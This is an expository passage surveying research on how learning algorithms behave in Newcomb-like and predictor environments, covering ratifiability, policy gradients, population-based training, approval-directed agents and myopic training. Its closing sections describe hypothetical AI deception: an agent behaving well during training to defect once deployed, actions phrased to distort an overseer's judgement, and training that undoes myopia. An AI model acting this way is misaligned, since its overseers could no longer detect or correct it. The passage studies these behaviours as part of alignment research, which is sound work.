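A ratifiable policy may exist that no learner of a given type can reach. Game theorists had already found this problem in fictitious play, a learning method in which each player responds to the other's past choices. Fictitious play can converge only to a Nash equilibrium, and Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that it sometimes fails to converge.

Bell and colleagues built the Repellor Problem to show that even a softmax learner can fail in this way. It has three actions in a cycle, with the first following the third. Each action's expected reward is the probability of the next action plus K times its own probability. If every action has a probability of at least ¼, then K = 4 × 13³ × (p₁ − ¼)(p₂ − ¼)(p₃ − ¼), and otherwise K is zero. The only strongly ratifiable policy chooses each action with probability ⅓ and has an expected reward of about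 2.03.

Suppose the probabilities drift slightly to 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32. K is then about 4.74, and the three actions have values of about 2.03, 1.84 and 1.88. The first action now has both the highest probability and the highest value, so the learner makes it even more likely. This pushes the learner away from the only policy it could settle on. Once an action's probability falls below ¼, the bonus disappears and the policy earns at most ⅓.

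They proved that, in this environment, the policy almost surely never converges. The proof requires that the learner explore infinitely often, use the same learning rate for all actions, and respond ever more sharply to differences between estimates, as a softmax learner does when its temperature falls to zero. It tracks the total gap between the estimates, which would have to shrink to zero for the policy to converge to even mixing. But when the gap is small, it grows on average. The rewards must also be random, so that the gap can't stay at exactly zero.

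The other case, loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, is simpler, but Bell and colleagues have conjectures and simulations for it instead of proofs. The opponent plays each move with the same probability as the agent, and a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Suppose the agent plays rock with probability 0.36 and the other moves with probability 0.32 each. Rock is then worth −2.88, paper −2.84 and scissors −3.28. Paper is the best move, which should lead the agent to play rock less, but rock is also better than the average of −3.00, which gives the agent reason to play it more. In the ordinary game, where a loss is worth −1, rock would be worth exactly the average. The heavy penalty for losing therefore makes a small imbalance grow.

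They conjecture that softmax learners with slow cooling do not converge here, based on five runs of a learner that used plain averages and a temperature of 1/log t. They also believe that the share of rounds in which an ε-greedy learner has played each move never settles. In five runs with an exploration rate of 0.01, the learner switched from one favourite move to the next at longer and longer intervals.

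Failing to settle does not reduce the learner's reward in this game. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to play each move with equal probability, which earns −3 per round. An agent that always plays rock always draws and earns 0, which is optimal. A learner that plays its favourite move 99% of the time, whichever move that is, draws almost every round and averages about −0.09.

### Long-run frequencies

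Bell and colleagues asked which long-run action frequencies are possible for learners that cannot settle on a policy. Their results cover single-state environments and learners whose probability of taking the action with the highest estimated value approaches 1, such as an ε-greedy learner whose exploration rate falls to zero. They proved three conditions that must hold if the action frequencies converge.

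If the learner keeps taking several actions, each in a positive share of rounds, those actions must all yield the same reward when the agent always takes the same one. The learner spends nearly all its rounds close to one deterministic policy or another, so its estimate for each of these actions approaches the reward for always taking that action. If one yielded less than the others, the learner would eventually stop taking it.

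When several actions each keep a positive share of the learner's choices, each must also have an alternative that is at least as good while the learner concentrates on that action. Otherwise, each time the learner returned to the action, it would have some fixed chance of staying with it forever, and eventually it would.

The last condition concerns an action that the learner tries infinitely often but whose share of choices shrinks to zero. Let U be the reward for always choosing any one of the frequent actions. If the learner tries the rare action mostly when its policy is close to always choosing one of the frequent actions, then either the rare action earns no more than U when the environment responds to at least one of those constant policies, or always choosing the rare action would earn less than U.

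In Death in Damascus, an ε-greedy learner can keep choosing both cities in a positive share of rounds, because always going to either one earns 0 and trying the other earns more. In the asymmetric version, it cannot do this, because always going to Aleppo earns 5 and always going to Damascus earns 0. It also cannot settle on going to Damascus almost every time, because Aleppo would earn 10 when tried and 5 as a constant choice, both more than 0. If the learner's choice frequencies converge, it therefore goes to Aleppo in almost every round and earns about 5, while a slowly cooled softmax learner earns 6.67.

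In Newcomb's problem, the conditions rule out a lasting mixture of the two actions, because always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 5. They allow the learner to two-box in nearly every round, as one would expect. The most surprising result is that they also allow it to one-box in nearly every round, even though two-boxing earns 15 when the learner occasionally tries it. This is because always two-boxing earns only 5, less than the 10 from always one-boxing.

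A calculation with average rewards shows how this could happen. Suppose an ε-greedy learner explores on 1% of rounds, keeps plain averages and currently favours one-boxing, which pays 9.9. Its exploratory rounds of two-boxing pay 14.9, so the average for two-boxing rises until it exceeds 9.9, and the learner switches. The predictor then expects two-boxing, which now pays only 5.1. The average for two-boxing drops below 9.9 after a round or so, and the learner goes back to one-boxing. This average stays near 9.9 if the learner has roughly one round that pays 5.1 for each exploratory round. The learner then two-boxes in about 2% of rounds and earns about 9.9 per round.

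If the exploration rate falls slowly to zero, the share of two-boxing falls with it. But the learner keeps switching to two-boxing, so its policy never converges, which is consistent with the main theorem. The calculation ignores random fluctuations, and the result depends on the learner's initial estimates. A learner that starts with a low estimate for one-boxing will favour two-boxing, get a reward of 0.1 when it tries one-boxing, and continue to favour two-boxing.

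### Are these learners causal?

An action value holds the environment's response fixed, much as CDT holds the contents of the boxes fixed. If a value-based learner explores forever and its policy converges, it must converge to two-boxing against a predictor of its policy, as CDT recommends. This agreement with CDT is the strongest argument for calling such learners causal.

The guarantee is weaker if exploration stops. Bell and colleagues proved a second version of their theorem that requires accurate estimates only for the actions the learner takes infinitely often. The limiting policy must then be weakly ratifiable, and always one-boxing qualifies. Suppose a learner tries each option once while it is equally likely to choose either, and afterwards always takes the option with the higher average payoff. The box is full on the one-boxing trial with probability ½, and the average for one-boxing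 is then 10. If two-boxing paid 5 on its trial, the learner one-boxes from then on and gets 10 each time. If two-boxing paid 15, the learner two-boxes and gets 5 each time, so after two more rounds the average for two-boxing is (15 + 5 + 5)/3 = 8.3. The learner then switches to one-boxing and gets 10 each time. If the box was empty on the one-boxing trial, the learner two-boxes for ever. Which option the learner settles on therefore depends only on whether the box was full on that trial.

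Ratifiability is also not specific to CDT, since Jeffrey proposed it within evidential decision theory. An evidential agent that knows its own action probabilities would two-box here as well. Bell and colleagues note that philosophers still disagree about whether a rational choice must be ratifiable. Their theorem shows that certain learners cannot settle on a policy they would have reason to abandon. This excludes one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but it leaves three policies in the coordination game, and the theorem does not favour the best one.

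Value-based learning may still be useful when others react to the agent. Bell and colleagues expect most real environments to be only partly Newcomb-like. For example, most of what happens around an automated car depends on what the car does, and only some of it on what other drivers expect. They think practical methods will probably extend value-based learning with ways to detect and correct its failures. They also mention learning expected reward as a function of the whole policy, which avoids the problem in principle, but they are unsure how practical this would be.

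### Environments that simulate the agent

A predictor may also use what the agent would do in a situation that hasn't arisen. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, by Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, studies "extended environments", which can run a copy of the agent and base rewards and observations on what the copy does. *Pseudo-visibility* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2021) explains that the environments of Bell and colleagues can depend on the agent's policy at the current step, while extended environments can also depend on how the agent would act after any other course of training.

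Tempting Button, one of Alexander and colleagues' examples, doesn't need this extra power. On a quarter of turns the agent sees a button and gets a reward of 1 for pressing it and −1 for not pressing it. On the other turns there is no button, and the environment checks what the agent would do if there were one, giving −1 if it would press and 1 if it would not. An agent that presses a visible button with probability b gets an average reward of 0.25(2b − 1) + 0.75(1 − 2b) = 0.5 − b per turn. Whenever the button is visible, pressing gives 2 more than not pressing, so a learner that compares action values will press, even though always pressing averages −0.5 per turn and never pressing averages 0.5.

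Four standard algorithms each ran for 100,000 steps with each of five random seeds. Q-learning scored −0.449, and DQN, which replaces the table of values with a neural network, scored −0.467. A2C and PPO, which adjust the policy directly, scored −0.498 and −0.242. By the formula, these scores correspond to pressing the button about 95%, 97%, 100% and 74% of the time, assuming the simulated copy presses as often as the agent does. A2C and PPO also did poorly, so the difficulty isn't limited to learners that choose by comparing values.

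Other extended environments depend on how the agent would act in histories that could never occur. In Ignore Rewards, the agent gets 1 if its action matches what it would have done had all its past rewards been zero, and −1 if not. Two agents that act identically in every history they can reach may therefore earn different rewards, because they would act differently in a history that neither can reach.

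Alexander and colleagues propose a modification for such cases, the "reality check". The modified agent checks whether it would have taken the past actions in its history. If so, it behaves normally. Otherwise, it repeats its first action for ever. In an ordinary environment the check never fails, so the agent's behaviour doesn't change. In Ignore Rewards, the simulated copy soon receives a history containing actions it would not have taken, and repeats its first action from then on. The environment then rewards one fixed action, which an ordinary learner can discover.

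They tested the reality check by combining CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, with each of two environments. One was Ignore Rewards, and the other rewards the agent for acting as if its learning rate were half as large. They ran DQN and PPO for 10,000 episodes each, with and without the check, and repeated the whole experiment ten times. The check significantly improved the performance of both algorithms in both environments. It helps by making the agent's hypothetical behaviour simple enough for the environment's response to be predictable, and it leaves the agent's underlying learning algorithm unchanged.

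Alexander and Pedersen describe a use for such environments in computer games. During training, a guard loses points whenever it acts differently from how it would act if the player were invisible. The guard should learn to ignore the player, unless the player comes close enough to the treasure it guards for a reaction to be worth the penalty. They suspect that current algorithms would have trouble discovering how the penalty works, and suggest adding to each observation the action that the agent would take if the player were erased from it. The penalty then depends on something the learner can observe, as in an ordinary environment. They argue for this informally and have not tested it.

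## Optimisers that score whole policies: policy gradients and evolution

Value-based learners miss the optimal policy in Newcomb's problem because they compare the two actions with the predictor's behaviour held fixed. Policy gradient methods optimise expected reward directly, and always one-boxing gives the highest expected reward. Whether they learn to one-box depends on how they estimate which policy changes will raise expected reward.

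### The two parts of the gradient

Take an environment with one state, and let r(a, π) be the expected reward of action a when the agent follows policy π. If the policy has an adjustable parameter θ, its expected reward is

J(θ) = Σ π(a) r(a, π),

summed over the actions. Changing θ changes the action probabilities, and in a Newcomb-like environment it also changes the rewards. By the product rule, the gradient dJ/dθ is the sum of two parts:

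score-function part = Σ (dπ(a)/dθ) r(a, π)

response term = Σ π(a) (dr(a, π)/dθ)

The score-function term is the gain from moving probability between actions while their rewards stay fixed, and the response term is the gain from the environment's reaction to the change in policy.

In Newcomb's problem with boxes of 5 and 10, suppose the policy's parameter is p, the probability of one-boxing. One-boxing is worth 5 less than two-boxing at every p, so the score-function part of the gradient is −5. The values of both actions rise by 10 per unit of p, so the response term is +10. The full gradient is therefore +5, which is the slope of the policy's expected payoff, 5 + 5p.

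The standard policy gradient theorem contains only the score-function part. Its proof in *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) relies on rewards and transitions for a given action not depending on the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about whole episodes, where the environment's transition probabilities contain no policy parameters and so drop out of the gradient.

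*Environment Parameter Gradient Theorem for Co-Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the learner can estimate the gradient from the episodes it generates, without knowing the environment's rules, which makes the method practical. The response term is harder to estimate, because the learner can't tell from rounds played at p = 0.5 what the rewards would be at p = 0.6.

### What REINFORCE learns

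After each round, REINFORCE multiplies the reward by the "score", the derivative of the log-probability of the action taken, and moves θ by a small multiple of the result. A common choice is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which gives a score of 1 − p after one-boxing and −p after two-boxing.

At p = 0.9, one-boxing earns 9 on average and contributes 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 to the update. Two-boxing earns 14 and contributes 14 × (−0.9) = −12.6. The average update is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 12.6 = −0.45, which lowers p, although the true slope of expected reward in θ is +0.45. In general the average update is −5p(1 − p), which is negative for every p between 0 and 1, so REINFORCE drifts towards always two-boxing. Many versions subtract a baseline, such as the average recent reward, to reduce noise, but this leaves the average update unchanged and so does not stop the drift.

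The same omission explains why A2C and PPO did badly on Tempting Button. The score-function part of the gradient with respect to the probability of pressing is +0.5, because pressing earns 2 more reward on the quarter of turns with a visible button. The response term is −1.5 and comes from the turns on which the environment checks what the agent would do. A2C and PPO leave out the response term, so they learn to press.

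Aryal and colleagues argue that the failures of value-based learning call for procedures that evaluate policies more directly. REINFORCE, a policy gradient method, does not achieve this, because it scores individual actions even though it stores and adjusts an explicit policy. Against a policy predictor, it moves towards the choice that CDT recommends.

A learner that omits the response term can still move in the right direction. In Death in Damascus, the score-function part and the response term are both 10 − 20p, so REINFORCE moves at half the speed towards visiting each city half the time, a policy on which an ε-greedy learner cannot settle. The two terms are equal because swapping the agent's draw with Death's would not change the reward. Newcomb's problem lacks this symmetry, since two-boxing when the predictor expected one-boxing gives a reward of 15, while one-boxing when it expected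 two-boxing gives nothing.

The coordination game has this symmetry too, with a score-function part of 3p − 1 and a full gradient of 6p − 2. Both are negative when p is below ⅓, so even a learner that follows the full gradient will end up always choosing b, the worse option, if it starts in that range, because gradient methods compare a policy only with its near neighbours.

### Crediting every call of the policy

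Suppose the predictor decides whether to fill the box by running the agent's policy once and looking at the action it draws. The policy then makes two draws per round, and the reward depends on both. Since both draws come from the same parameters, the correct update multiplies the reward by the sum of their scores. At p = 0.5, each score is +0.5 for one-boxing and −0.5 for two-boxing, and the four combinations are equally likely:

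| Agent's draw | Predictor's draw | Reward | Update crediting the agent's draw | Update crediting both draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | 10 | +5 | +10 |
| One box | Both boxes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes | One box | 15 | −7.5 | 0 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | 5 | −2.5 | −5 |
| Average | | 7.5 | −1.25 | +1.25 |

Crediting the predictor's draw restores the response term and reverses the direction of learning. To do this, the training code must record the predictor's call as one of the agent's own actions, but ordinary code records only the moves the agent makes in the environment. If the predictor instead reads p and fills the box with that probability, there is no second draw from the policy to record. A designer who knows this rule can still treat a full box as a one-boxing draw, because both have probability p.

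Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, reach the same calculation through philosophy. Like Neal, they consider a CDT agent that thinks it may be the predictor's simulation. If it gives equal probability to being the simulation and being the real person, one-boxing is worth 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500 more than two-boxing. Their general rule, Generalised Thirding, sets the probability of being at a particular call in proportion to how often that call is expected to occur. They prove that such an agent can ratify a policy exactly when no small shift towards any action would raise expected reward. The optimal policy always meets this condition, but other policies may too.

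One of their examples has three such policies. Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora. Theodora decides twice, with no memory of the other occasion, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if she alone defects, 2 if both defect and 0 if she alone cooperates. On each occasion, Theodora acts as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea and copied the majority with probability ⅚.

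This makes seven calls of Dorothea's policy, six of them simulated, so she gives probability 1/7 to being herself. If she cooperates with probability p and Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability F, Dorothea values cooperating over defecting by

(24 F p(1 − p) − 2)/7,

which is one seventh of the slope of her expected reward. The ratifiable policies are always defecting, cooperating with probability of about 0.36 and cooperating with probability of about 0.88. They earn about 2.08, 1.68 and 2.19, so one of them is the worst policy available. A learner that credits all seven calls will climb to 0.88 if it starts above 0.36, and will otherwise end up always defecting. A learner that credits only Dorothea's own act sees a slope of −2 everywhere and always defects. The same bookkeeping applies to an agent that meets the same situation twice without knowing it, as the absent-minded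 driver does, and to players who share one policy in a game.

Some predictors cannot be modelled as running any fixed number of simulations. Cooper and colleagues show that suitable beliefs still exist if the predictor's response is differentiable, and they find them by using simulations that match the response near the current policy. For a learner, this amounts to knowing how steeply the response changes with the policy. Some algorithms for performative reinforcement learning try to estimate this from data.

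### When the predictor has the seed

When the predictor knows the random seed, one-boxing gives a reward of 10 and two-boxing gives 5, regardless of p. The response term is therefore zero, the score-function part is 10 − 5 = +5, and ordinary REINFORCE learns to one-box.

A learner that averages its past rewards also one-boxes here, so one-boxing doesn't show that a learner compares policies. You can distinguish a method that scores acts from one that scores policies only if the predictor tracks the policy rather than the sampled action.

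### Perturbing the whole policy

Another approach avoids crediting individual actions. A finite-difference method runs the policy with slightly different parameters and compares the total rewards. In Newcomb's problem, a policy with p = 0.6 earns 0.5 more per round than one with p = 0.5, so the estimated slope is 0.5/0.1 = +5, the full gradient. Evolution strategies work similarly, but add random noise to all the parameters at once, run each altered policy, and move the parameters towards the alterations that earned more. The measured rewards include the effect of the predictor's reaction, so these methods need no model of the predictor.

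Scoring whole policies takes a lot of data. At p = 0.5, rewards are 0, 5, 10 or 15 with equal probability, so their standard deviation is about 5.6. The learner needs roughly 1,000 rounds with each policy before the 0.5 difference in average reward is twice its standard error.

The predictor must also react to the altered policy while that policy is running. Suppose its predictions are based only on the average policy, which one-boxes with probability m. An altered policy that one-boxes with probability p then has an expected payoff of 10m + 5(1 − p), which falls as p rises. The search therefore favours two-boxing, and m falls. Comparing whole policies leads to one-boxing only if the predictor can tell the compared policies apart.

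Abrupt responses cause a different problem. Suppose a predictor fills the box whenever one-boxing is the more likely act. A policy that one-boxes with probability p earns 15 − 5p when p is above ½ and 5 − 5p otherwise, so the best policies one-box just over half the time and earn almost 12.5. The response term is zero on either side of the jump, so gradient ascent lowers p from 1 to ½ and then below ½, where the box is empty.

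A finite-difference method that compares p + 0.1 with p − 0.1 detects the jump only when p is between 0.4 and 0.6. If p starts above 0.6, it will hover around 0.6 and the agent will earn about 12. If p starts below 0.4, it will fall until the agent always two-boxes. Discontinuous responses also limit the philosophical approach. Cooper and colleagues describe cases in which no reasonable beliefs about being a simulation make CDT compatible with the optimal policy.

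### Selecting among learners

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested what happens when ordinary training is supplemented with a procedure that compares whole learners. Their learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by ½ and raises its next reward by 1, so the score-function part is −½ and the response term is +1. Dividing the Newcomb payoffs of 10, 0, 15 and 5 by ten and subtracting 1 gives their reward table, with cooperation as one-boxing and the previous move as the prediction.

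The learner's policy has a single parameter and receives no observations. Krueger and colleagues trained it using REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero, so each move received credit only for the immediate reward. They wanted it to defect because they were concerned about systems that change their surroundings to make their own task easier. It almost always defected when trained without any outer procedure.

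They then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though the reward and the inner algorithm were the same. More frequent replacement made cooperation more common.

Selection might favour cooperators because it rewards them over a longer period. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer REINFORCE loop that maximised the total reward over each interval. This loop produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step, whereas population-based training did so even at one step. They suggest that population-based training exploits a correlation, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated just before and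 so is likely to have a higher current reward.

Q-learning with a discount factor of zero and an exploration rate of 0.1 can pick up the same correlation without any outer loop. It kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. An ε-greedy learner mostly repeats its last move, so it estimates the value of cooperating mainly from rounds that followed cooperation.

Krueger and colleagues largely removed the effect by rotating the learners through copies of the environment, so that each faced the consequences of another learner's move. Selection then stopped favouring cooperation, because it helped a rival. Some cooperation remained, up to 20% of moves with ten learners and one-step intervals.

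### Evolution of one-boxers

In population-based training, selection acts on fixed parameters, but it can also act on the principles by which agents reason. *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (Albert and Heiner, 2001; journal version 2003) studies this in a model with two populations, predictors and the players whose choices they predict. The model randomly pairs predictors with players. Predictors can observe a player's type and so predict the player's choice.

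There are two types of player. One uses the Backtracking Principle, taking their own predictability into account when calculating expected utility. They reason that if they took one box, the predictor would have expected it, so they take one box. The other uses the Disconnection Principle, ignores their own predictability, and takes both boxes.

Albert and Heiner conclude that evolution favours the Backtracking Principle, given predictability. With the small payoffs and predictors who always recognise a player's type, backtrackers earn 10 and the others earn 5. If players leave offspring in proportion to their earnings, the ratio of backtrackers to others doubles every generation, so backtrackers who start as 1% of the population become a majority after seven generations. Albert and Heiner also give a causal analysis to show that the result needs no unusual assumptions about causation. A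 player's type exists before the prediction and determines both the prediction and the choice, so no influence has to run backwards in time.

The result depends heavily on whether the predictors can observe types. If they recognise a type with probability s, backtrackers earn 10s and two-boxers earn 5 + 10(1 − s), so backtrackers do better only when s exceeds 0.75. If the predictors know only the share x of backtrackers and fill the box with probability x, backtrackers earn 10x and two-boxers earn 10x + 5. Two-boxers then take over, and average earnings fall to 5. A model with only two recognisable types also leaves out players who look like backtrackers but take both boxes. Such a player would earn 15 and spread at the backtrackers' expense.

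*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) simulated a population of 10,000 agents playing a prisoner's dilemma. The game pays 7 each for mutual cooperation, 4 each for mutual defection, and 10 to a lone defector against 1 for the cooperator. Some agents always defected, as CDT agents would, some always cooperated, and some followed functional decision theory (FDT), one of the logical decision theories, under which an agent chooses the output of its own decision procedure. Before each game, an agent received an imperfect signal of its opponent's type. In every generation, 1% of agents reproduced, with high earners more likely to do so, 1% died, with low earners more likely to do so, and 0.1% changed type at random.

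When the signal was 90% accurate and the types were equally common, FDT agents cooperated only with opponents who appeared to follow FDT. They earned 6.8 on average in the first generation, against 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and came to dominate. At 60% accuracy or below, they always defected and had no advantage. About 65% accuracy was enough for them to take over eventually.

The payoffs explain this threshold. Cooperating raises an agent's payoff by 3 if the opponent also follows FDT and has received the right signal, and lowers it by 3 otherwise, so cooperating is better only if the chance of meeting such an opponent exceeds one half. Once the unconditional cooperators have died out and the other two types are equally common, that chance is 0.45 at a signal accuracy of 0.6 and 0.51 at 0.65.

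Topper also started one population with nine CDT agents for every FDT agent. At first, FDT agents behaved like CDT agents, so selection favoured neither type. Mutation randomly changed agents' types, which slowly evened out the numbers. Once the two types were about equally common, FDT agents began cooperating with each other and FDT took over. Without mutation, the ratio stayed near nine to one.

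These prisoner's dilemma runs did not include EDT agents. An EDT agent that treated its own choice as evidence about a similar opponent would probably cooperate in the same cases, so the runs show an advantage over CDT but do not distinguish FDT from EDT.

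## Agents rewarded by an overseer, and when the reward is given

The learners described so far got their reward straight from the environment, as money in a box or points in a game. Many systems instead get it from an overseer, a person or program that scores what the agent did. The overseer has to estimate how much good an act did, and in a Newcomb-like environment its estimate can depend on whether it uses EDT or CDT. The agent may also follow either theory when it tries to get a high score. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, worked out whether the overseer's theory or the agent's determines the resulting behaviour.

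### The overseer's two formulas and the agent's two

Oesterheld uses a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The causal past influences the agent's action A, which influences the causal future. In Newcomb's problem, the past includes whatever the predictor examined, and the future includes the money the agent receives. The overseer sees the action, and possibly an observation O of the world, and computes the reward R. It may also have private information e about how to compute the reward, for example because the designers could not express all their values in a form the agent can use. Oesterheld assumes the overseer knows everything the agent knows.

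The reward is an estimate of U, the utility that the designers attach to the state of the world. The overseer can compute it in two ways:

evidential: r = E(U | e, a, o)

causal: r = E(U | e, do(a), o)

The agent can choose the action with the highest E(R | a), as EDT recommends, or the one with the highest E(R | do(a)), as CDT recommends. Here do(a) means that an outside intervention sets the action to a.

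An overseer who believes in CDT considers two-boxing rational, but once the agent has taken both boxes, she believes it probably got only $1,000. With a 90% accurate predictor, she estimates its expected winnings at $101,000, against $900,000 for an agent that took one box. If she gives these estimates as rewards, the agent will learn to one-box. To teach it to two-box, she has to give rewards that she knows are poor estimates of what it won.

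### Scoring the outcome or scoring the act

If the overseer sees how much money the agent made, both of the overseer's formulas give that amount as the reward. An EDT agent expects a reward of 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for both, so it one-boxes. A CDT agent that thinks the million is there with probability ½ expects 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for both, so it two-boxes.

Suppose that someone secretly spends the winnings on the designers' goals, and the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. An evidential overseer gives a score of 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both, whatever was in the opaque box. Even a CDT agent then takes one box, because its choice causes the score. A causal overseer who thinks the million is there with probability ½ gives 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for both, so even an EDT agent takes both.

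| Overseer scores | Agent | Overseer | Expected reward, one box / both | System behaves like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the outcome | CDT | EDT | 500,000 / 501,000 | CDT |
| the outcome | CDT | CDT | 500,000 / 501,000 | CDT |
| the outcome | EDT | EDT | 900,000 / 101,000 | EDT |
| the outcome | EDT | CDT | 900,000 / 101,000 | EDT |
| the act alone | CDT | EDT | 900,000 / 101,000 | EDT |
| the act alone | CDT | CDT | 500,000 / 501,000 | CDT |
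| the act alone | EDT | EDT | 900,000 / 101,000 | EDT |
| the act alone | EDT | CDT | 500,000 / 501,000 | CDT |

When the overseer scores the outcome, the agent's theory decides. When it scores the act alone, its own theory decides.

Oesterheld's proof uses the law of total expectation, which states that one's current estimate equals the average of the estimates one might hold after learning more. If the overseer has seen enough of the outcome that the action tells it nothing further about U, then E(U | e, a, o) and E(U | e, do(a), o) are equal, and it doesn't matter which formula the overseer uses. The result then depends on how the agent weighs the possible observations. After one-boxing, the overseer may observe $1,000,000 or nothing. An EDT agent gives these weights of 0.9 and 0.1, while the CDT agent above weighs them equally. By the law, the weighted average of the overseer's estimates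 is E(U | a) for the EDT agent and E(U | do(a)) for the CDT agent.

If the overseer scores the act alone, the reward depends only on the act and the overseer's private information, and the act is not evidence about that information. E(R | a) and E(R | do(a)) are therefore equal, so it doesn't matter which the agent maximises. Averaging the reward over the private information gives E(U | a) or E(U | do(a)), depending on the overseer's formula.

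Real overseers often have some information of both kinds, which Oesterheld's two extreme cases do not cover. Suppose the overseer sees the payoff in a random fraction q of rounds and scores the act in the others. For a CDT agent with an evidential overseer, one-boxing gains 799,000 in rounds where the overseer scores the act and loses 1,000 in the rest, so the agent one-boxes unless q is above 99.875%. For an EDT agent with a causal overseer, one-boxing gains 799,000 in rounds where the overseer sees the payoff and loses 1,000 in the rest, so the agent one-boxes once q is above 0.125%. With these payoffs, almost any mixture of the two theories leads to one-boxing, because the gap between the acts is 799 times larger under EDT than under CDT.

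Oesterheld advises designers who want the overseer to settle such questions to have it assign the reward before it learns anything new about the world. This will make the reward less accurate, which may slow learning. If the overseer looks at both the act and the world, the designers need to align both its decision theory and the agent's.

The theorem covers a single decision, which can be the choice of a whole policy. It assumes that the agent already has a model of the world and that the analyst knows whether the agent implements EDT or CDT. Oesterheld left open which theory, if any, describes existing reinforcement learning algorithms. If the overseer scores only the act, each act earns a fixed score, so a learner that averages its rewards ends up making the overseer's choice, even against a policy predictor. If the overseer scores the outcome, the learner faces the same problem as one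 that collects the money itself.

The model also leaves out non-causal links, such as the one between two copies of a program, whose choices match because they share code. Standard causal graphs cannot represent such links. Oesterheld expects the results to carry over to graphs that can, but the proofs do not cover those graphs.

### Christiano's approval-directed agents

Oesterheld's model follows Paul Christiano's proposal in *Model-free decisions* (2014) to build agents that take whichever action their overseer would rate highest, instead of agents that pursue a goal in the world. Christiano had already said, without proving it, that the overseer's decision theory would determine the agent's choices. He considered it essential that the overseer look only at the action, not its consequences.

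One attraction is that nobody has to find the correct decision theory before building the agent. Christiano argues in a follow-up, *Abstract approval-direction* (on Arbital), that if our best current theory had plainly repugnant consequences, the human would give a low rating to the actions the theory recommends, and the agent would not take them. A goal-directed agent with the same theory built in would lack this check.

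The overseer has to know what the agent knows. Christiano's example is an AI that must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The human only has to judge which box is more likely to contain the diamond, given the AI's evidence and the time the AI has to think. Christiano hopes that people can make these judgements with help from other AI systems, but he considers it an open question whether those systems can explain everything a powerful agent understands. If they cannot, the agent may have evidence about a predictor that the overseer lacks, in which case Oesterheld's assumption fails.

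Christiano also lists a danger that remains when the overseer never sees an outcome. The agent optimises its proposed actions for the rating, so the description of an action could by itself distort the judgement of the person reading it. He reports another objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky in a comment on Arbital. A model trained to predict human approval might infer that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, but with notions of utility and counterfactuals that differ from theirs. It could then take a disastrous action because that action is optimal under the decision theory it learned. Oesterheld's theorem does not answer this objection, because the theorem concerns an agent that maximises the overseer's actual score.

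### Training with a short horizon

When an overseer scores the action itself, the reward doesn't depend on the outcome. Designers can also keep later consequences out of learning by crediting each action only with the reward that immediately follows it, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. This is called myopic training. In *Open Problems in Myopia*, Hubinger and Mark Xu call the resulting agents "time-limited myopic". Their main example is an agent that imitates a human. If it is myopic, it has no reason to imitate badly now to make its task easier later.

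A discount factor of zero does not guarantee that an agent ignores its future rewards. In prisoner's dilemma experiments by Krueger and colleagues, population-based training made learners with a discount factor of zero cooperate with their own later selves.

An example adapted from theirs shows how this happens even if selection takes place after every step. Five learners all cooperate and earn 0 each. One switches to defecting, earns ½, and selection copies it over another learner. In the next round, the original defector earns −½ because its previous move was a defection, while the new one earns ½. A round later, both earn −½ and the three cooperators still earn 0. Selection then starts replacing the defectors with cooperators, and after two more rounds no defector is left. Each learner stays in its own copy of the environment, so defecting lowers its own reward in the next round.

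Q-learning was the other algorithm that sometimes cooperated. In the full set of runs, 10 of 30 learners mostly cooperated, and some still did so after 50,000 steps. But Krueger and colleagues had started every learner with an invented memory of a bad experience with defecting and had set its first "previous move" to cooperation. Learners without a start of this kind always defected. The population-based result did not need such a start, so it is the stronger evidence that training can undo myopia.

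Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that learns to predict which article a user will click. Showing a user an article raises that type of user's interest in its topic, and users who like what they see come back more often. Selecting among 20 recommenders every ten steps made them accurate sooner, but also made the users' interests and the mix of users change faster. This extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Rotating the learners through copies of the environment, which had worked in the prisoner's dilemma, did not help here. The researchers think the method is unsuitable once the copies have drifted apart, since each may then require different behaviour.

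### A decision theory that ignores other agents

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites these results as a reason to look for myopia in the agent's reasoning and not only in its discount factor. "Lonely" CDT differs from CDT in that, before choosing, the agent removes from its causal model every link through which its act would influence other agents' decisions or its own later ones. It treats those decisions as having fixed probabilities.

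The aim is to rule out deception, which works by influencing what others decide. In one test problem, an agent passes through a training stage and then a deployment stage, and cannot tell which one it is in. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the run, because an overseer is watching. Defecting in deployment earns 4, and never defecting earns 0. An agent that defects with probability d expects

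d + 4d(1 − d) = 5d − 4d²,

which is highest at d = ⅝. The best policy therefore behaves well three times in eight, in the hope of reaching deployment. The LCDT agent assumes that nothing it does in training can affect the overseer, so only the deployment stage matters to its choice, and there defecting is better. It always defects and earns only 1 instead of about 1.56. The designers want this result, because they find out about the bad intention during training.

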